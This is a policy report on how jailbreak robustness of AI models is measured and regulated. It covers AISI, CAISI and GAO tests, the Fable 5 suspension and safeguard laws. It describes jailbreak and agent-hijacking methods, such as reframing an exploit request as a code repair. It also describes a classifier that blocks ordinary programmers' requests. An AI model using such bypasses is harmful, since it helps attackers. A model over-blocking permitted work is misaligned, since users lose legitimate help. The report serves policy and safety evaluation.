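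OpenAI's figures show that a fixed refusal threshold could block less dangerous models and pass a more dangerous one. If the company had required every model to refuse at least 90% of its cyber jailbreak prompts, Astra, the most dangerous of the four models compared here, would have passed with 91.5%. Its confidence interval, 88.4% to 94.4%, extends below the threshold. GPT-6 Sol (79.8%) and GPT-6 Luna (87.5%) would have failed, although OpenAI rates both as less dangerous in cybersecurity. GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed by 31 points, partly because the prompts were built to beat models like it.

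A developer could also reach 90% by making the model refuse more harmless requests or by dropping difficult prompts from the test. The number can mislead even if the developer doesn't cheat. If the rule for GPT-5.6 had been that the model must solve less than 1% of the benchmark tasks under the most effective known jailbreak, OpenAI would have met it by fixing that one jailbreak, even though UK AISI kept finding others.

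These are good objections to a pass mark on a fixed set of prompts, but they are weaker against deciding in advance what result would stop a release. A developer could promise not to release a model if a named team of experts, using any methods they choose, finds a universal jailbreak within, say, 100 hours. This test would stay useful for longer because the experts would bring new methods each time, and the developer couldn't pass just by patching old attacks. OpenAI's framework already lists attack success for a given level of resources as a possible measure.

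GPT-5.6 would very likely have failed a test like that, which may be part of why no company has adopted one. A company can also change any threshold it sets for itself. OpenAI's framework lets the company reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, stay more protective than the competitor and judge that overall risk doesn't meaningfully rise.

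Anthropic's minimum standard avoids some of these problems by requiring classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. Testers could run today's attacks on both the old and new systems, so the comparison would stay current as attacks improve. But the first system was built for the models of 2025, and matching it may not be enough for a model that can do much more harm once someone bypasses its classifiers.

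## How do government evaluators test and report safeguards?

Companies that write their own release standards also judge whether they have met them, while government testers have no model to sell. Three public bodies have published results on safeguards, each in a different form. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives how long the UK institute's experts took to find universal jailbreaks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), publishes attack success rates for US and Chinese models, as in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tried to get attack plans from four chatbots and described the outcome in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026).

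| Body | Result | Safeguards during the test | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Expert time to a universal jailbreak | Developer's safeguards, sometimes with account bans off | Forbidden answers, nearly as accurate as an unguarded model's |
| CAISI | Attack success rates | In 2026, system-level safeguards on US models only | The model fully complies, or the agent does the attacker's task |
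| GAO | One trial per chatbot | Live products | A plan that GAO could verify as feasible |

### Ten minutes and seven hours

By the end of 2025, UK AISI had evaluated more than 30 AI systems and found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. Its best-known comparison covers two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that got the earlier system to answer questions about biological misuse. Jailbreaking the later system took more than 7 hours and required a new attack.

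The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called this a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations and said safeguards were making "huge strides". The arithmetic is right, since 7 hours is 42 times 10 minutes, but it compares only two systems and, as far as AISI's description shows, one search on each.

Search times depend heavily on luck. Suppose that a jailbreak is equally likely to turn up in any minute of a search. For two equally strong systems, the probability that the second search takes at most $x$ times as long as the first is then

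$$P(\text{ratio}\le x)=\frac{x}{1+x}$$

This gives 97.5% for $x=39$, so in 95% of cases luck alone would produce a ratio between 1/39 and 39. An observed ratio of 42 is therefore compatible with a true ratio from about 1.1 to 1,600. Real searches don't quite fit this model, and an expert who starts with a known attack isn't relying on chance. The change in the kind of attack is better evidence of progress than the factor of 40, because an attack that anyone could look up was enough to break the earlier system, while breaking the later one required an expert to invent something.

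Other differences between systems can produce gaps almost as large. Davies gave rough times for several of them in the 2025 talk.

| What differs | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of request, same model | About 10 minutes for other harms | About 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Developer, recent models, biological misuse | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The 40-fold improvement occurred in one of the most heavily defended fields, and AISI found much less progress elsewhere. A minister who reads only that figure could overestimate how much safer chatbots in general have become. Even within a field, some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. Models whose weights anyone can download were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones, according to the summary of Davies's talk.

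AISI also checked whether more capable models resist attacks better. It compared scores on GPQA, a benchmark of hard science questions, with the average success rate of attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness ($R^2=0.097$). The trend was slightly positive, and Davies attributes most of the improvement in safeguards to deliberate investment by companies. A regulator therefore can't assume that a developer's newest model is also its best protected. This finding is based on attack success rates rather than search times, and a competition on AI agents may not reflect how well models guard biological information.

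### What the clock leaves out

Davies calls the time to a jailbreak "a pretty rough metric". Like the hours spent in a bug bounty, it depends on who is searching and what the developer lets them see. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes unusually deep access for tests that began in May 2025. The UK team could use prototypes of the safeguards and model versions with some protections removed, and could read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off account bans for the tests. The team filed more than a dozen vulnerability reports, and OpenAI fixed problems in its classifiers, product settings and enforcement.

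Outsiders without this access would usually need longer. OpenAI reports that, towards the end of the work, developing a universal jailbreak triggered many moderation flags. On the live product, those flags would probably have led to a ban before the attacker finished. The number of flags, or of accounts an attacker would lose to bans, might be more useful to a regulator than the hours the attack took.

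Later results are harder to compare. The reported time for GPT-5.5 was six hours, an hour less than the earlier 7-hour result. Each time comes from a single search, so the difference is very weak evidence that safeguards had weakened, even if the access and the kind of request were the same.

UK AISI broke GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing, but OpenAI does not say exactly how long this took. The jailbreaks appeared to preserve the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks, and by launch OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks UK AISI had reported. The time taken in each round would have made these results much more informative. A search that took 2 hours in the first round and 20 in the last would suggest that the fixes had made the whole system harder to attack, while 2 hours in every round would mean that OpenAI had only been removing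 one jailbreak after another.

A developer can use expert search times to decide whether to plan for a skilled attacker getting through. That plan was warranted for every system UK AISI had tested by December 2025. Repeated searches by the same team could also show whether a developer's safeguards are improving. But the times don't measure what share of ordinary misusers would succeed or how much harm they could then do. AISI cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the information could be wrong or too hard for a novice to use. AISI also didn't name the systems, as in its 2024 results, so the comparison doesn't help buyers.

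### CAISI's comparison with DeepSeek

CAISI's published results look more like a benchmark. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (V3.1, R1 and R1-0528) with four US models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, with public jailbreaks, the DeepSeek models gave detailed answers to harmful requests in 95 to 100% of tests. The US models complied with the same requests in 5 to 12% of cases.

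A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to sampling error, but its cause is less clear. TechRepublic writes that CAISI ran the models from their weights instead of through the developers' services, so the results reflect "the base systems themselves". This is very unlikely to be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights aren't public. Safeguards outside the model may have protected any models that CAISI reached through a company's service, but DeepSeek's downloaded weights would lack them.

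The fairest comparison is with gpt-oss, the only one of the US models with downloadable weights. If it also complied in only 5 to 12% of cases under the same conditions, differences in training would be the natural explanation for the gap. A single range for all the US models doesn't show gpt-oss's individual result.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind US ones in "performance, cost, security and adoption". It also found them far more susceptible to agent hijacking, NIST's term for prompt injection. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* mentions risks to developers, consumers and national security, and connects the evaluation to the US government's AI Action Plan, which calls for assessing foreign AI while securing American leadership.

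The figures give a company good reason to add safeguards before it puts downloaded DeepSeek weights into a product. But all three Chinese models came from one developer, so the results are a poor basis for ranking countries. NIST also describes CAISI as part of its effort to advance American leadership in AI. That gives readers a reason to check the settings of any comparison between American and foreign models, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

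### GLM-5.2 and unequal safeguards

CAISI did publish those settings for its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It tested Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the system-level safeguards that the public gets, including classifiers where the developer used them. It ran GLM-5.2 and two other Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, on its own servers without adding such safeguards.

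CAISI's reason for this approach is that it tests each model as a user would receive it. A company that buys access to Opus 4.8 gets Anthropic's classifiers, while one that downloads GLM-5.2 gets none unless it installs them. The comparison is fair for choosing between those two options, but it can't establish which developer trained its model better to refuse. CAISI could have investigated that too by running the jailbreak tests on the versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without system-level safeguards that it used for its capability tests. This would have separated the effect of training from the effect of classifiers.

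CAISI also didn't test GLM-5.2 on Z.ai's own online service, and it warns that results there might differ.

The cybersecurity test used 30 requests with clearly malicious or unauthorized purposes. CAISI sent them with and without jailbreaks, and for each model it reported results for the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests either way. The most effective jailbreak tended to make the model's answers less detailed, which a compliance rate alone would not have shown.

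Thirty requests is a small sample for comparing models. Even if a model refused all 30, its true rate of compliance with such requests could be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. Picking the best of 30 jailbreaks, on the other hand, tends to overstate the success rate. If every jailbreak worked on 10% of requests, independently of the others, the best one would more likely than not score 23% or higher on a set of 30 by chance. CAISI avoided this problem in its hijacking test by choosing the strongest attack on one set of cases and measuring it on another, but it doesn't describe such a split for the jailbreaks.

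The way a request was framed changed the result far more. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions, but it never refused on ten exploit-writing tasks from ExploitBench, which stated no malicious purpose. An official who saw only the jailbreak chart would think GLM-5.2 was well protected in cybersecurity. In biology, it complied more often than the US models and gave more detail, though CAISI didn't check whether the answers were accurate.

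Low attack success rates are weak evidence that an open-weight model is safe, because users can remove its refusal training. CAISI therefore treats its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. The model's capabilities are a better guide to the danger from a determined attacker with their own servers. CAISI rated its cyber capabilities level with those of Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

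Hijacking rates don't have this weakness, because the person running the agent has no reason to remove its defenses. CAISI tested four malicious tasks in emails, calendar events and documents, using the best of 31 public attacks for each combination of task and material. None hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then had an automated system search for new attacks, using one task and one kind of material, and repeated the search five times. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US models. A company deciding whether to let an agent read its email should give the second result more weight, because the first covers only attacks that were already public.

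A buyer can use CAISI's attack success rates to compare how well particular configurations resist known attacks. The rates aren't enough to decide whether a government should allow the release of open weights, because that depends mainly on what the model can do once its safeguards are removed.

### One exploit instead of a rate

Besides making comparisons, CAISI had a role in restoring Claude Fable 5 after the model was suspended over one jailbreak. It also works with developers to find flaws in their products. In July 2025 it examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. According to OpenAI, CAISI found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to attackers. The team combined them with an agent hijacking attack and could then take control of the computer systems available to the agent and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged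 in.

The full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, and it would surely have done the same if the attack had worked only 5% of the time.

### GAO's covert tests

GAO's result, like CAISI's exploit, is a demonstration rather than a success rate, but it was produced for Congress. Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, had asked GAO to review malicious uses of AI. In spring 2026, investigators tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, the four most-used chatbots. Experts helped them choose two scenarios, one involving mass casualties and the other economic harm, and they randomly assigned each chatbot to one scenario.

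All four chatbots produced plans that GAO judged feasible, each in less than 12 hours. The safeguards reacted every time, by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators bypassed them with common techniques. GAO worked out with experts which parts of the plans it could safely check, then assessed the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

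The study's main strength is that GAO checked whether the information would help an attacker. CAISI's biology test measured compliance and detail but not accuracy, and UK AISI warns against treating compliance as a measure of risk. GAO also tested live products covertly, so its investigators faced account suspensions. OpenAI had turned these off for UK AISI in 2025.

ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) notes that GAO tried each chatbot once. Four successes in four trials don't show that such attempts always work. If each attempt had the same chance $p$ of succeeding, all four would succeed with probability $p^4$, which is 5% when $p$ is about 0.47. The result is therefore compatible with any success rate from about 47% upwards, and this calculation assumes that the four products and two scenarios are interchangeable.

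Readers can't use the study to rank the companies either, because GAO identified the chatbots only by letters. It also removed details that could help an attacker, though it shared findings with the companies on request. GAO's 12 hours aren't comparable with UK AISI's 7 hours, because GAO timed how long it took to produce a whole plan, while AISI timed how long it took to find a reusable jailbreak. GAO says the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

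It is also unclear how much the chatbots added. GAO's summary states that the information "wasn't new" and that the chatbots assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. Testing that claim directly would mean giving a second team the same task and the same 12 hours with only a search engine. UK AISI ran a similar comparison on capability, in which non-experts who used AI models to write a biology laboratory protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have. Congress could learn how much the chatbots help an attacker from a result in this form, but not from GAO's four successes.

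GAO finished the report on October 16 and made it public on November 18, at least five months after the tests. All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models or safeguards in the meantime. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's IT and cybersecurity audits, nevertheless said that the technology "in its current state" can be dangerous. The tests are direct evidence only about the products of spring 2026, but one verified success per product was enough to show that someone could get past the safeguards of widely used chatbots and obtain a feasible plan.

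### Who gets to test, and who sees the results

UK AISI wrote in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had until then mostly shared its results within government and with AI companies, so its public figures are a small selection from its work. The US government finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

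Access to new models can depend on diplomacy. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked the two companies to keep new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The companies had just launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

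OpenAI describes its agreements with both institutes as voluntary, so a developer can also decline testing. When a system card contains no result from UK AISI, a reader can't tell whether the institute found nothing, found something the developer left out, or never tested the model.

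## Why was Claude Fable 5 suspended over one jailbreak and then restored?

Developers can decline CAISI's tests, but the US government can enforce export controls. In June 2026, it issued an export control order against Claude Fable 5 after researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak, and Anthropic took the model offline for 18 days. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days before the order, claiming that over 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing had produced no universal jailbreak.

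### What Anthropic claimed at launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They were one model with two levels of safeguards, like their 5.1 successors, and only Fable 5 was for the general public. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the underlying model finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a risky request in cybersecurity or biology, they pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. The safeguards activated in under 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

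Anthropic said the bounty "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing" and that outside red-teaming organizations then failed to find one too, ITPro reported. The bounty hunters made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks that worked only on specific tasks, according to SC Media. In a separate automated test, the attacker had 400 turns and could go back whenever the safeguards blocked it. The attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic cautioned that most of these tasks were simple and said it had seen no successful jailbreak on more realistic ones.

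Testers in the bounty found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one per 330 hours of similar effort. They found two task-specific jailbreaks, or one per 500 hours. At that rate, 500 members of the public each searching for an hour a day would find about one a day. An estimate based on two discoveries is very rough (the 95% interval runs from one per 140 hours to one per 4,100), but Anthropic was releasing the model to an enormous number of people, so the bounty gave good reason to expect a task-specific jailbreak soon after launch. Anthropic had warned that it was probably impossible to make any model fully robust.

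A well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator made the first public claim of a jailbreak almost at once. Anthropic rejected it, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The company argued that a true jailbreak must bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack. It found that some of the published answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources.

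### From a phone call to an export control

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had told the company about a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

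The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday, June 12. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and provided no details.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign national use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, and the order also covered its foreign employees. By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to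 advanced AI.

After two weeks of talks, the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What Amazon's researchers had shown

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, a security expert who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, to review the Amazon paper. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but complied when the researchers presented the task as an ordinary repair. They then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs, using several manual steps.

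Anthropic's June 30 account adds that in one case Fable 5 wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. This code may have been a script for checking a repair. Such a script often has to try to trigger the flaw, so running it on unrepaired code can show that an attack works.

Anthropic's main defense was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals similarly argued in an open letter that models of this class were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Moussouris added that defenders need exactly this behavior, and that trying to remove it would make the model worse for them.

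Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. One told Axios that the administration didn't consider other companies' models national security threats because they had not passed the bar set by Mythos. On this view, the threat depends on what a model can do without its safeguards, and the Amazon paper had shown a way past them.

The comparison with weaker models doesn't fully answer that concern, because the Amazon test of Fable 5 used flaws that those models could also find. On harder code, where Mythos 5 finds flaws that Opus 4.8 misses, the same technique might have given an attacker something new. Anthropic could check this by trying the technique on such code, but its June 30 post doesn't report doing so.

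Officials also objected to Anthropic's behavior. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) cites a source familiar with the administration's thinking who said Anthropic had at first dismissed the report as "not a real issue", and a source close to the company who denied that it had refused to resolve the matter. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, an administration adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to act and that the government issued the controls reluctantly. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in handling the flaw.

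The accusation is hard to assess from anonymous accounts of phone calls, but one version of it is weak. An official complained to Axios that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. The same is true of practically every developer, since by the end of 2025 UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry.

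The government also knew about the release beforehand. Anthropic says it had explicit approval to deploy Fable 5, though a source close to the company said only that officials had received several notices and hadn't objected.

### What the government put in writing

Lutnick's June 12 letter doesn't help much in judging the jailbreak. It mentioned neither cybersecurity nor Jassy's meeting, according to Gizmodo, and relied on a rule about the risk that foreign military intelligence will use American technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the rule covers a defined set of countries, while the order covered all foreign nationals, and that Lutnick didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The essay also questions whether answering someone's prompts over the internet counts as an export.

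On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind the decision. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether other public models had the same capability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. He said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not "on a phone call." When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he referred them to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). He confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order and said that no such review was required.

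The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the suspension. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had also fallen out with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, though Sacks denied any connection. So the case is poor evidence that a jailbreak like Amazon's would be enough to get another company's model withdrawn.

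### One success against 1,000 hours of failure

Amazon's finding was consistent with the bounty result. Anthropic had claimed that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and the Amazon researchers hadn't found one either. The finding did refute the belief that the 1,000 hours meant nobody could get past the safeguards, but anyone who already knew about the two task-specific jailbreaks would have learned much less from it.

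Kaur's way of weighing a failed search also works for a successful one. Suppose somebody would find a limited jailbreak within days in 99% of unsafe systems and in 90% of acceptably safe ones. Finding one multiplies the odds that a system is unsafe by only 99/90, or 1.1. If the figures for a universal jailbreak were 50% and 5%, finding one would multiply the odds by ten. These invented numbers show why a real jailbreak can still be weak evidence that a model is unusually dangerous.

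A demonstrated jailbreak is still easier to explain than a clean testing record. An executive can describe it to a cabinet secretary in a minute, without statistics. To see why 1,000 hours of failed attempts should still count as evidence, the secretary would have to know what the testers were looking for, what they did find and how many such jailbreaks a safe model would have.

### The fix that blocked over 99%

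Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behavior described in the Amazon report, and announced that the classifier stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic said, the model might give information, but without enough detail to help an attacker. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* described the fix as a single filter tuned to one technique.

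The figure amounts to an attack success rate below 1% for one attack that Anthropic had already trained against. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it made. To support the claim at 95% confidence, it would need about 300 attempts with no classifier failures, or about 470 with one. Anthropic also doesn't say how much the test prompts differed from the training examples. If they were close copies, the result would show little about other ways of asking for the same thing.

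The figure also doesn't cover new techniques. A classifier that recognizes the behavior rather than the wording might stop some of them, but testing it on the old technique can't show how many. OpenAI faced the same limit with GPT-5.6 a few weeks later.

The new classifier may have changed little even for attackers using the known technique. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5, and Anthropic had just reported that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration. In June it had also said that other public models could find the flaws without any bypass. The classifier could still be useful on harder code, where Fable 5 might do better than Opus 4.8, but only if the technique can unlock abilities that, in Anthropic's view, the Amazon report hadn't exposed.

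The classifier disrupted ordinary programmers' work. Anthropic acknowledged that it would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. If it wrongly blocked one extra request in 200, a programmer making 100 requests a day would, on average, have one blocked every other day and get an answer from the weaker model instead. Moussouris later complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". Some of the disruption was temporary, since Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1, released in September, has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

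The percentage was also only part of the settlement. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic when he lifted the controls: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. None of these commitments sets a maximum attack success rate.

CAISI tested the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that assessment covers the old safeguards, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of protection that the department had judged inadequate on June 12. Anthropic's account doesn't include any test results, so outsiders can't tell how much the new classifier improved the safeguards.

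### Minor, narrow harmful and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's June 30 post sorts jailbreaks into three kinds, according to which requests they get past the classifiers. The first kind gets through only requests in what Anthropic calls a safety margin. These requests are probably harmless, but the classifiers block them anyway so that an attacker who gets slightly past them still reaches nothing dangerous. The second kind gets through ambiguous requests, such as finding vulnerabilities, and the third gets through clearly harmful ones, such as building a chain of exploits.

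| Kind | What the attacker gets | Anthropic's view on June 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Answers in the safety margin, or sometimes to ambiguous requests | Covers every Fable 5 jailbreak reported so far |
| Narrow harmful | One specific kind of harmful help | Usually of low to moderate severity |
| Universal | A whole class of harmful help | None found for Fable 5 |

The bounty claim covers only the last row, so the 5.4% success rate in the automated test and the absence of universal jailbreaks can both be true.

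The scheme doesn't settle the argument over the Amazon report, because someone still has to decide where each request belongs. Anthropic itself describes finding vulnerabilities as ambiguous, and its classifiers are supposed to block it. The exploit demonstration is harder to classify. Anthropic considers it routine defensive work because weaker models can do it, but an official could reasonably consider working exploit code harmful even if weaker models can also write it. Anthropic published the scheme after the dispute began and had a strong interest in how requests were classified. Moussouris gave some outside support for Anthropic's view, but she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper, and Anthropic had given it to her.

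The three kinds also mix how much harm a jailbreak allows with how many tasks it works on. A technique that gets a model to repair almost any flawed code is broad, but each repair may be harmless, while a technique that unlocks only a single attack on a power grid is narrow but could be catastrophic. The severity scale that Anthropic and its partners began drafting after the suspension scores breadth separately from the capability an attacker gains.

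Nobody had agreed before the launch on which jailbreaks would justify withdrawing the model, and the settlement left that open. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but Spencer Fane's lawyers found no defined criteria in his letter for doing so.

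## What do laws require developers to show about resistance to misuse?

Lutnick's letter didn't define how serious a jailbreak must be to bring back the controls on Fable 5, and most AI laws don't define a serious jailbreak either. They require developers to test their models, write down how they manage risk, or publish a summary, and they mostly let the developer choose the test. Of the main texts, only a Chinese standard sets a minimum refusal rate.

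| Text | What it requires on resistance to misuse | Number for safeguards | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Appropriate resilience to attacks, for high-risk systems | None | Due in August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Documented adversarial testing | None | In force |
| EU code of practice | Safeguards that hold up well enough against jailbreaks, and a report to the regulator | None | Voluntary |
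| California, SB 53 | A published framework and summaries of risk assessments | None | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | None | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| US Executive Order of June 2, 2026 | Nothing | None | In force, voluntary for developers |
| China, standard for generative AI services | Tests of forbidden and permitted questions | At least 95% and at most 5% refused | In force, used in government registration |

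### Europe requires testing

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but usually not to general-purpose chatbots. Providers must make high-risk systems resilient to outsiders who try to change their behavior, for instance with manipulated inputs. They must also declare the system's accuracy and the metric used, but the article doesn't prescribe an attack success rate. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but the European Commission proposed delaying it to December 2027 at the latest.

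Article 55 matters more for the models described in system cards. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them with standardized, state-of-the-art protocols, and carry out and document adversarial testing. These requirements concern the testing method, but researchers have not agreed on a protocol for jailbreak tests, so a developer can choose among many that give very different numbers. The requirements have applied since August 2025, though providers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. Since August 2026 the Commission can fine violators up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

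Most large developers rely on the code of practice to show that they comply. Its Safety and Security chapter calls for safeguards that are robust enough under pressure such as jailbreaking, but doesn't define "enough". Developers define their own risk tiers and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, in which they justify its release. The report should also describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For example, a developer could write that it would reconsider the release if experts found a universal jailbreak in under ten hours. The code doesn't require anything this specific, and the public sees at most a summary of the report.

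### California requires disclosure

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in American states and abroad, that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53 has required this since January 1, 2026.

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten topics, including the thresholds it uses for dangerous capabilities, how it reviews whether its mitigations are adequate before release, and how it uses third parties to check that they work. With each new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. These summaries can appear in a system card. The section does not mention jailbreak tests, so a developer could probably comply without publishing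 any attack success rates.

The section requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, which turns a company's promises into legal duties. Awkwardly, this makes developers that make specific promises easier to hold to account than those that make vague ones. If a developer promised to keep its violation rate below 1 in 20, as xAI once did, the state's lawyers could check that figure against the system card, but they would have very little to check if it had promised to "sufficiently minimize" risk. Developers can also change their frameworks, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

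*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the general approach. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own methods and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. The checking is weak for safeguards. The section requires developers to keep any text they redact from published documents for five years, but not the individual attempts and verdicts needed to recalculate a percentage.

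The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's SB 53. Illinois has since passed its own law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three states' laws together as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

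### Washington measures capability

The Executive Order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, calls for a classified benchmark of a model's cyber capabilities and a threshold for designating it a "covered frontier model". Developers who choose to take part give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order doesn't call for testing how well safeguards resist misuse, and it rules out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5 instead.

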